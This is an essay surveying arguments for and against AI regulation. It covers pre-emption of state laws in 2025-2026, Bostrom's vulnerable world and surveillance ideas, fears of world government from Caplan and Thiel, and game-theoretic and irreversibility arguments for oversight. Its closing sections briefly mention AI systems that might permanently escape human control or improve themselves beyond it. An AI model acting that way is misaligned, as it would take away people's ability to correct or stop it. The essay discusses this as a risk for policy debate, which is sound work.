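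In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI companies put the world at risk, but he says this isn't enough to justify regulation, because governments may have worse incentives than the companies. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects politicians to neglect it, as they neglect public debt and climate change. He adds that governments want AI for their armies, and cites nuclear technology, whose civilian use they regulated strictly while building enough weapons to threaten everyone.

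Tabarrok also expects politicians to use fear of AI for other purposes. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Another senator asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok's main precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that environmentalists won in the 1970s. He says it now delays solar and wind farms while exempting oil and gas, and he expects permits for AI models to go wrong in much the same way.

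Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Tabarrok had not proved his case. David Mathers replied that a state can restrict private laboratories whether or not it builds military AI, and that slowing commercial research would slow the military work that depends on it. Another reader pointed out that Tabarrok had picked one law that backfired. To show that AI rules will probably backfire too, he would have to explain why that law is a better guide than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol, which the reader considers successes.

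On the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked Tabarrok why anyone should trust firms instead, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. He answered that firms care about the future because it affects what they are worth today. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This is a good answer for soil, because the farmer owns it. But an AI company doesn't own most of what a catastrophe would damage, and most of the losses would fall on people who hold none of its shares.

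Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, took regulatory capture more seriously than most supporters of regulation. He wrote in the same discussion that he had thought it the most likely outcome, and that this had made him question whether his own work was helping. But he thought leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be even more dangerous. He proposed that, at a minimum, companies publish what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. He also thought companies would find a simple pause harder to manipulate than a complicated scheme of tests and safeguards.

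### What delay costs

Regulators may draw press coverage for approving a dangerous product but rarely for delaying a useful one. Andreessen made the case against delay most forcefully in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Yun argues more calmly that a rule may prevent a particular harm and still leave people worse off if it slows innovation enough.

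Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a loose online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos. Its early texts appeal to thermodynamics, claiming that the universe tends to produce systems increasingly good at capturing energy and using it up, that intelligence and markets are such systems, and that people should help the process along. Some also deny any special loyalty to biological life. Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that the process is good, since disease also spreads by natural processes and people are right to resist it.

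In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett, another researcher, estimated how many people would die because of a delay. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, or roughly 56 million of 8 billion people. If advanced AI would end death as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would mean the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the pause is worth having if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

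Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds of avoiding disaster by at least ten percentage points. Barnett thought an effect that large very unlikely, because he put the total chance of disaster at not much above 10%. He still found it plausible that a pause could bring a smaller improvement, though he doubted most accounts of how it would help.

This threshold is probably too high, because no technology would prevent every death in its first year. If AI prevented a tenth of them, a one-year pause would need to reduce the risk by only 0.07 percentage points. But the required reduction grows with the length of the delay, and a ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk by seven points if AI would otherwise prevent every death. The calculation also doesn't justify rules that delay useful products without making anyone safer. Andreessen and Yun have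 a strong case against those rules, and many people who want a pause would agree with them.

Politicians usually have a different worry, which is losing to China. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that countries can gain security by dismantling safety oversight the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each government drops its safeguards for fear that the others will pull ahead, but Abiri argues that AI's security problems call for stronger rules. His argument is strongest for risks that a country's own models create at home, and it doesn't remove the fear that a rival will ignore the rules.

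### Code as speech and the right to compute

Some opponents of regulation would object even if it were competent and cheap, because they think people have a right to write and run software. Their favourite precedent is encryption, which the American government classed as a weapon. The Internet Governance Project, a research group sympathetic to market-led development, describes a decades-long attempt to keep strong encryption from civilians and fears that national security officials will treat AI the same way.

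In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the text in which programmers write software, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a demand for official permission before publishing. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. This makes the case a weaker precedent than people often suppose.

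Later courts accepted that code is speech but gave governments more power to regulate it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges reasoned that code also does something when it runs, and that the state may regulate what it does. Requiring a licence to publish a paper about AI, or the source code for training a model, would face a serious constitutional objection. The trained parameters of an open-weight model are a harder case, because they are numbers that nobody can read for ideas. Running thousands of chips in a data centre looks much more like operating a factory than publishing.

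Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, state restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts normally reserve this test for fundamental rights. But the act lists interests that qualify, so the state may still act against fraud, harmful deepfakes, and data centres that create a nuisance for their neighbours. The act also requires anyone who puts an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy.

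Under the act, Montana would find it hard to license every programmer but probably much easier to stop a project that threatened to kill people. The word "lawful" also limits the act, because the legislature can still outlaw a particular use if the restriction passes the test. And the act, as a state statute, can't bind Congress.

The blog From the New World makes a moral version of the argument in a post against licensing. If somebody uses email to cheat people, the police punish the cheat, not the inventor of email. According to the post, AI tools will become as common as email within a decade, so licensing them would mean licensing nearly everyone. The argument is persuasive when a person chooses to misuse a tool, but less so for the break-in at Hugging Face, where there was no criminal user to punish.

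### Hanson's case against a pause

Robin Hanson, who objected to AI regulation in 2023, returned to the subject in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post is mainly about a strong global limit on powerful AI. He thinks "pause" is a misleading name for it. Nobody seems close to a dramatic advance in controlling AI, so the limit would last as long as regulators kept worrying, which could be a very long time.

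Hanson's main argument is that AI is quickly getting cheaper. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the true rate might be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. At tenfold, something that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years, compared with $37 million at threefold and $37,000 at thirtyfold. More firms and countries could then afford powerful AI, so a regulator trying to keep the same control would have to watch more of them, and eventually ordinary hardware as well as AI chips. Hanson adds that no clear line separates AI from other software and that agencies tend to expand anyway, so he sees a real risk of an agency that covers most computing.

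Regulators could avoid some of this by covering only the most powerful systems at any given time. Hanson replies that if regulators held those systems back, everyone else would catch up and come under the rule too. Many countries would soon have to obey, which he thinks would require something like a world government, whereas today's global regulators can do little more than scold. He also thinks people learn to control things mostly by working with examples, so preventing powerful AI from existing would teach them little about controlling it.

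Hanson infers more from the price estimate than it supports. It measures the cost of answers, but the cost of training a model that can give them may fall more slowly. A cap on new models also wouldn't stop anyone from studying the old ones, which are still far from fully understood. One Overcoming Bias reader objected that a pause could help even without brilliant insights, because companies in a hurry make careless mistakes they already know how to avoid, and attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes. Another pointed out that governments have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that very few actors could ever make nuclear weapons or get the materials.

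Hanson concedes that even an unreliable and damaging remedy can make sense if the danger is bad enough, so his case depends heavily on how bad he thinks the danger is. In what seems to be a reply to a reader, he put a low probability on AIs killing all humans soon, and added that a successful AI civilisation would have high value even without humans. Someone who shares his doubts about regulators but not this view of human extinction could reasonably favour regulation.

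### No rules, or existing law

Effective accelerationists come closest to wanting no rules at all, though they have no agreed legal programme. Andreessen opposes new restrictions on building AI but wants the police to use existing laws against people who commit crimes with it. In his 2023 debate, Hanson accepted that AIs should follow the rules that bind people in similar roles, so an AI without enough expertise couldn't give medical advice. Tabarrok thinks some rules against misuse are reasonable but doubts that governments would stop at those. Most of these writers would rely on liability to deal with other harms.

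Other sceptics would go further. James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, sets out principles for AI rules in *Rules for Robots*. He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide everything. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general but supports targeted rules against catastrophes. He is puzzled by writers who say they want such rules but oppose each bill that contains them.

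Existing law leaves a gap because hacking statutes generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when AI agents break into a company that nobody told them to attack.

### The fight over state laws

In Washington, free-market opponents of AI regulation have mostly sought pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

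The administration then acted against state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, says a president has no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

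The White House also asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA had estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The $561 billion figure rests on the group's own assumptions. A bipartisan House draft in June was milder, combining federal rules with three years of pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July.

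In September, several heads of AI companies called for the industry to slow down. Trump answered on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). This claim about existing law is very loose, since it leaves the president to decide what the companies may do. Despite his suspicion of the companies, Vance wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping America ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

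The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed but called the accord only "a start", and the one-page text mentions possible future laws.

After the Democrats' victory in November, broad pre-emption looked much less likely. On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to three years of pre-emption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel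 on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and his argument is close to Hayek's. If nobody knows which rules will work, fifty legislatures trying different ones should learn more than a single Congress. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, replied that conflicting rules are expensive, especially for small firms, and may drive some services out of a state. But he and the other panellists agreed that AI needs more oversight than it has.

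## The charge that AI regulation is or becomes totalitarian

Critics who call AI regulation totalitarian may mean one of three things. Some think any government oversight of AI is totalitarian by nature. Others accept that a modest law does little damage in itself but expect it to lead to tyranny later. Still others think governments can't control AI effectively without totalitarian powers, so milder rules are bound to fail.

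Refuting one of these claims doesn't refute the others. An audit law might be compatible with a free society and still give officials powers that their successors abuse. If only a police state could control AI, today's laws would be too weak to work, but that wouldn't make them totalitarian. The claims also need different evidence. A definition of totalitarianism is enough to test whether oversight is totalitarian by nature. Whether oversight leads to totalitarianism depends on what governments do with new powers, and whether control needs a police state depends largely on how easily people could build dangerous AI in secret.

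Few writers defend the claim that all oversight is totalitarian. It appears mostly in loose language, as when critics of Plan A called a register of data centres a "global panopticon". Peter Thiel mainly argues that fear of AI will lead to a tyrannical world government, and the economist Bryan Caplan had the same worry about fear of catastrophic risks in general. Matthew Barnett argues that an indefinite ban would eventually need a police state. The blogger Brian Chau claims in a headline that AI safety requires totalitarianism, but his post mostly argues that regulation will lead to it.

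### An audit law, a chip register and a research ban

The table applies the five questions about totalitarian rule to the Illinois audit law, the register of data centres in Plan A, and a ban on research into AI systems that help build their successors.

| Question | Audit law | Chip register | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state claim authority over private life in general? | No, only over large developers | No, only over data centres with AI chips | Not on paper, but enforcement could extend to people's own computers |
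| Can courts, legislatures and newspapers still oppose the government? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the government keeps its reasons secret |
| Must people profess an official doctrine? | No | No | No |
| Does the state punish people for what they are or might become? | No | No | No, but a vague ban lets officials choose whom to punish |
| Does the state control nearly all communication and economic life? | No | No | No, though it restricts communication in one field |

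Neither the audit law nor a chip register has any of the features of totalitarian rule. The audit law gives work to outside auditors, who can disagree with both the company and the government. Officials could misuse a chip register, for example by threatening a cloud company that served the government's critics. But the company could still take them to court, and newspapers could report the threat.

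A research ban comes closest to fitting the charge. People do research in conversation, in notebooks and on laptops, so enforcing a ban would bring the state nearer to private life than regulating AI chips would, since the chips sit in large buildings. Unless the ban has the clear definition that Lorica asked for, officials will decide case by case what it covers.

The United States has had something similar since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" rule, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the start, whoever works it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article. The rule severely limited speech, but a small magazine could still oppose the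 government in court and eventually publish.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a much harsher ban. Suppose physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The American government might then have banned nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories, without daring to explain why. Universities would have had to close their physics departments, and many teachers and students would have lost their places. Courts and newspapers can't properly judge a ban whose reason is secret, and security checks on physicists would single people out for what they might do. Even so, this government would be authoritarian in one field rather than totalitarian, because it would have no official doctrine to impose and no control over the rest of the economy.

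Bostrom expects that such a ban would fail anyway, because somebody would work out the secret or leak it. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. The state would then be inspecting private life in general. Audits and registers are therefore not totalitarian by nature, but the charge becomes fairly plausible when the state tries to stop something anyone could do at home.

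### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics often cite Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as an admission that safety requires a surveillance state. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people can't put a ball back after drawing it. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

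His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when over 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
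- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output lasting over a decade. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

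| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people gain by each doing slight damage | Global warming of 15°C or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
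| 0 | Responsible people use a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if others hold back too |

Bostrom's famous surveillance passage is about type 1. If one person in a million wants to destroy a city and can do it at home, even certain punishment won't deter everybody, so the police must catch people while they are still preparing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI systems analyse the recordings live, and if something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and may question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for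 abuse.

Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else people could use such a system. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money at that price by preventing ordinary crime. But the $140 figure is an assumption about future technology, and he doesn't estimate what the system would have cost when he wrote.

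Of the five questions, the panopticon plainly fails the one about private life, because the state would see and hear almost everything. It wouldn't require anyone to profess a doctrine, and on paper it would punish only forbidden acts. But a government that wanted to suppress its opponents would have everything it needed. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism", a phrase Ronald Bailey also used about face recognition.

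The paper doesn't recommend building the panopticon. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says it gives one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. He warns that despotic governments could use better surveillance to survive rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He would start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

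Still, the critics have some grounds for citing Bostrom. He says that a *general* ability to survive inventions of type 1 would require constant surveillance of the whole world, perhaps set up before anybody knew what the invention was. He suggests that governments could build the system and keep it on standby, and that several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use it. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it would remove the need for a more brutal one in a crisis. That is possible, but it requires a good deal of trust in whoever inherits the system.

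The critics wrongly assume that the surveillance passage describes Bostrom's remedy for AI. His note on the race to build superintelligence puts it under type 2a, because a leading developer might release an unsafe system to avoid being overtaken by an even less careful rival. For dangers of that type, he doubts that watching the public would help much, and he thinks stronger domestic control could make conflicts between states worse. The freedom tag would become relevant if people could build catastrophic AI on ordinary hardware. Robin Hanson expects falling prices to push AI in that direction, but regulators can find frontier data centres without monitoring the whole population.

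### Chau's reading of a 2023 proposal

Brian Chau thinks he has found a more direct admission in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In his article on the paper, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World, he writes that Anderljung and his colleagues had independently concluded that "total authoritarianism" is necessary.

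Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems with regulating frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to make a released model reliably safe, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. They propose that governments set safety standards, require registration and reporting so that regulators know what developers are building, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the development or release of frontier models. The standards would include risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring of the model after release. Among AI rules, these measures are moderately strict, and none of them involves monitoring the general public.

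Chau calls the three problems synonyms for freedom. He sees unexpected capabilities as just innovation, and the spread of models as people using their right to share software. He has a point about open-weight models, since a rule against publishing them would take away something many people value. But a model can be innovative and still help someone make a weapon, so calling its capabilities innovation doesn't address the danger. His complaint that the paper cites real benefits and only hypothetical harms was stronger in 2023 than it is after the break-in at Hugging Face.

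The post also contradicts its title. Chau praises the plan as a competent way to put AI companies under government control, and he concedes that aiming at AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users". If the plan would work without touching normal users, controlling AI companies doesn't require totalitarianism. He might reply that controlling the companies isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he doesn't argue this in the post.

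His better argument is that the state could go on to capture the companies and deputise them to censor or attack individuals, and he gives social media as a precedent. This is a real danger, because if people come to do much of their reading and writing through a few AI systems, an official who can withdraw a developer's licence can also hint at what those systems should refuse to discuss. Legislators could reduce the danger by limiting the grounds on which a regulator may refuse a licence and letting companies appeal to the courts, though Chau expects passionate bureaucrats to ignore such limits.

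### Caplan on a tyranny that lasts

Bryan Caplan worried more about a world with only one government than about bureaucrats. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). In a summary for Econlib (2005), he observed that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

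Caplan argues that these regimes softened partly because the founding tyrant died and his successors had less appetite for terror. The successors and their subjects could also see that freer countries were richer and better armed, and some subjects escaped. A totalitarian world government would have no richer or better-armed rivals, and its subjects would have no other country to escape to. New technology might also prevent succession, for example if medicine could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

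Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, in a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008). His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He concluded that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes may be making something worse more likely, and that history shows people underrate moderation and inaction.

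Caplan said himself that these figures are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. If a thousand-year tyranny would be exactly as bad as the devastation of civilisation, then on Caplan's figures creating a world government would be worth it only if it cut the risk of devastation by about 25 percentage points. The 25% may overstate the danger of a world government that countries formed by agreement, because it also covers the case in which one country conquers all the others. Somebody who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny would accept a smaller reduction.

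According to a review by Bayesian Investor (2008), Caplan also thought that totalitarian governments would be worse at foreseeing disasters, though in some ways better equipped to handle those they took seriously. If that's right, a police state might be bad at protecting people from AI, because its scientists would hesitate to report that the ruler's favourite project was dangerous.

Caplan's argument has little bearing on most AI regulation. An audit law in Illinois leaves the number of countries unchanged, and so would a treaty between America and China, even one with inspectors. Developers could not escape a worldwide limit on AI by moving, but people could still flee a tyrant by crossing a border. Caplan's estimates matter much more for proposals that would give one body enough force to overrule every government. Bostrom's paper allows for that. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis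 is concerned, a single superpower could in theory suffice if it became strong enough to impose a solution on everybody else.

### Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel combines the fear of world government with Christian theology, but his political argument doesn't depend on the theology. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he discussed two early twentieth-century stories, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charming leader comes to rule the world, and neither author really explains why people let him. Thiel thinks they would do it out of fear. Since 1945 people have been able to imagine weapons that could destroy everything, and he expects frightened people to give power to anyone who promises to protect them.

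Thiel thinks that controlling AI would mean stopping anyone from programming it, so a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He thinks only a world state could do that, and objects that nothing outside such a state could check its power. He compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape, and suspects that taxes would be very high. The Cato Institute also argues that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet".

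He grants that new technologies are dangerous but thinks that stopping them is more dangerous. Without economic growth, he argues, people can gain only at one another's expense, so politics becomes nastier and more totalitarian. This is a reasonable argument against halting technology in general, but it's much weaker against a rule that covers a few frontier developers and leaves everyone else free to innovate.

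Thiel calls this future ruler the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who gains power before the end of the world. He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from one of St Paul's letters. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he described the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the antichrist", according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*.

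In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe, a researcher at his investment firm, published "The Pope and the Antichrist" in the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses the threat of catastrophe to justify sweeping powers, and whom campaigners for treaties and AI moratoriums unknowingly help. But most of the essay seems to be about what Pope Benedict XVI secretly believed. According to Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI’s Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist*, Thiel and Wolfe conclude that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic, of being the Antichrist. Letters from Leo objects that they treat even Benedict's silences as evidence, so nothing could count against their theory. The essay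 adds very little to the political case Thiel made in 2024.

David Gibson, a scholar of religion at Fordham University, thinks Thiel misreads Benedict, whose writing about the apocalypse concerned the future of the Church (RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*). An article in Deseret News (2025) argues that calling somebody the Antichrist in a country as Christian as America is a political act, because it invites people to fight them. Lichtenberg complains that the label also ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the merits of a particular rule in good faith if the people who want AI rules are serving the Antichrist. Lichtenberg adds that the theory is convenient for Thiel, since everyone who might regulate his companies stands condemned under it. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

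Thiel has a harder time with the objection that he is helping to build the state he fears. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments. In a 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether an Antichrist who had stopped technological progress would use Palantir's existing tools. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing", as quoted in The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*. He then said that the whole world had already submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years. That doesn't answer Douthat, and it counts ordinary safety rules as submission, even though people changed governments, sued regulators and founded companies such as Palantir during those years.

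The political argument has other problems. Thiel claims that nobody who worries about catastrophes ever mentions the danger of a world state, and he infers that people should worry about it more. But Caplan's chapter on that danger appeared in 2008 in a standard book on catastrophes co-edited by Bostrom. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution involves forcing people not to hold too diverse a set of views. Bostrom considered changing people's motives, but he concluded that this would be hard and would offer very partial protection.

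The history of nuclear weapons is also evidence against the prediction that fear will produce a world state. The Hoover interview included a clip from a frightening 1946 film about atomic energy with the message "one world or none". People had good reason to be afraid throughout the Cold War, when the two sides at one point had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. They still didn't create a world government, and Bostrom complains that decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Fear of AI could have a different result, perhaps because the danger would arrive faster, but Thiel needs to explain why it would.

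Thiel's views on China are also in some tension with his fear of a world state. In Aspen in mid-2026, he said that Pope Leo XIV was "working for the Chinese Communists" by calling for international regulation of AI (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). He reasoned that some Americans might listen to the pope while people in China would not, so only the American side of the race would slow down. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who shared the stage with him, thought the greatest danger was abandoning the institutions that have sustained democracy. Thiel replied that those institutions had become a cause of paralysis.

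Thiel continued his campaign in Nashville that autumn, accusing Barack Obama and the pope of exploiting AI's unpopularity. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, notes that this increasingly separates him from the heads of the AI companies, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. None of those three has asked for a world government. If China refuses to join an agreement, as Thiel expects, American rules might make America lose its lead, but they won't create a single state that rules everyone.

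## The case for oversight of technologies that can do irreversible harm

People can support oversight of AI without thinking highly of governments. Many of them would agree with Hayek that nobody knows enough to plan an economy, and would rather let people try things and fix whatever goes wrong. They think this approach may fail with the most powerful AI, because some mistakes would leave nobody able to fix them.

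### When trial and error stops working

Suppose a company releases an update that makes its customers' phones crash. The customers complain, the engineers fix the bug within days, and other companies learn to test for it. No official had to foresee the problem. Trial and error works here because the damage is small and everyone survives to learn from it.

Other mistakes are harder to correct. Nobody can recall a published open-weight model, for example, though the rest of the world can still adapt. If AI systems killed everyone or permanently escaped human control, nobody could apply the lesson. The same is true of Bostrom's "black balls," technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

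Small risks of irreversible disaster add up. If each new generation of models had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of avoiding one for 20 generations would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Developers would have run a risk of about 18%, even though each release looked fairly safe. A clean record would also be weak evidence that they were being careful enough, because a 1% risk per generation would still produce 20 generations without a disaster about 82% of the time.

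Supporters of oversight conclude that delaying a safe model is better than releasing a fatal one, because people can end a delay. Andreessen would answer that deaths among people waiting for a cure are irreversible too. He is right, but the survivors can still decide that the policy was a mistake and change it, which no one could do after an extinction.

The case for oversight is that AI could do irreversible harm, that most of the people it endangers haven't agreed to the risk, and that compensation can't help anyone who is killed. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify much control, since people are allowed to risk their own lives by climbing mountains. Supporters of oversight add that a firm slowing down alone would lose ground to its competitors, and that many of the people building AI say it is dangerous.

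Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, has warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. These warnings are a reason to investigate, but they don't measure the risk. They can also be good advertising, because a company that calls its model terrifyingly powerful is also claiming that the model works well. An article in Lawfare uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products.

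### A race neither firm wants

Suppose two AI firms are deciding whether to spend six months on safety tests before releasing their next models. The table gives each firm's profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting what accidents would cost the firm itself. The figures are invented.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 9 |
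| Firm A skips the tests | A earns 9, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B tests, A earns 9 by skipping the tests and only 6 by doing them. If B skips them, A earns 3 by skipping too and only 1 by testing. So A should skip the tests whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. They end up with 3 each when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test wouldn't help much, because each firm would still gain 3 by breaking it. The table also leaves out harm to everyone else, and that harm gives the public a stronger reason than either firm has to want the tests.

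Now suppose the law requires the tests and fines any firm that skips them $4 billion. A firm that skips them earns $5 billion instead of $9 billion if its rival tests, and loses $1 billion instead of earning $3 billion if its rival doesn't. Testing is now more profitable in both cases, and each firm earns more than it did without the rule.

The rule works only if the government can enforce it. If inspectors caught half of the violations, the expected fine would be $2 billion, and a firm whose rival tested would still earn more by skipping the tests ($7 billion instead of $6 billion). The government would have to raise the fine above $6 billion or catch more violations. The rule would also do less good if a foreign competitor could ignore it.

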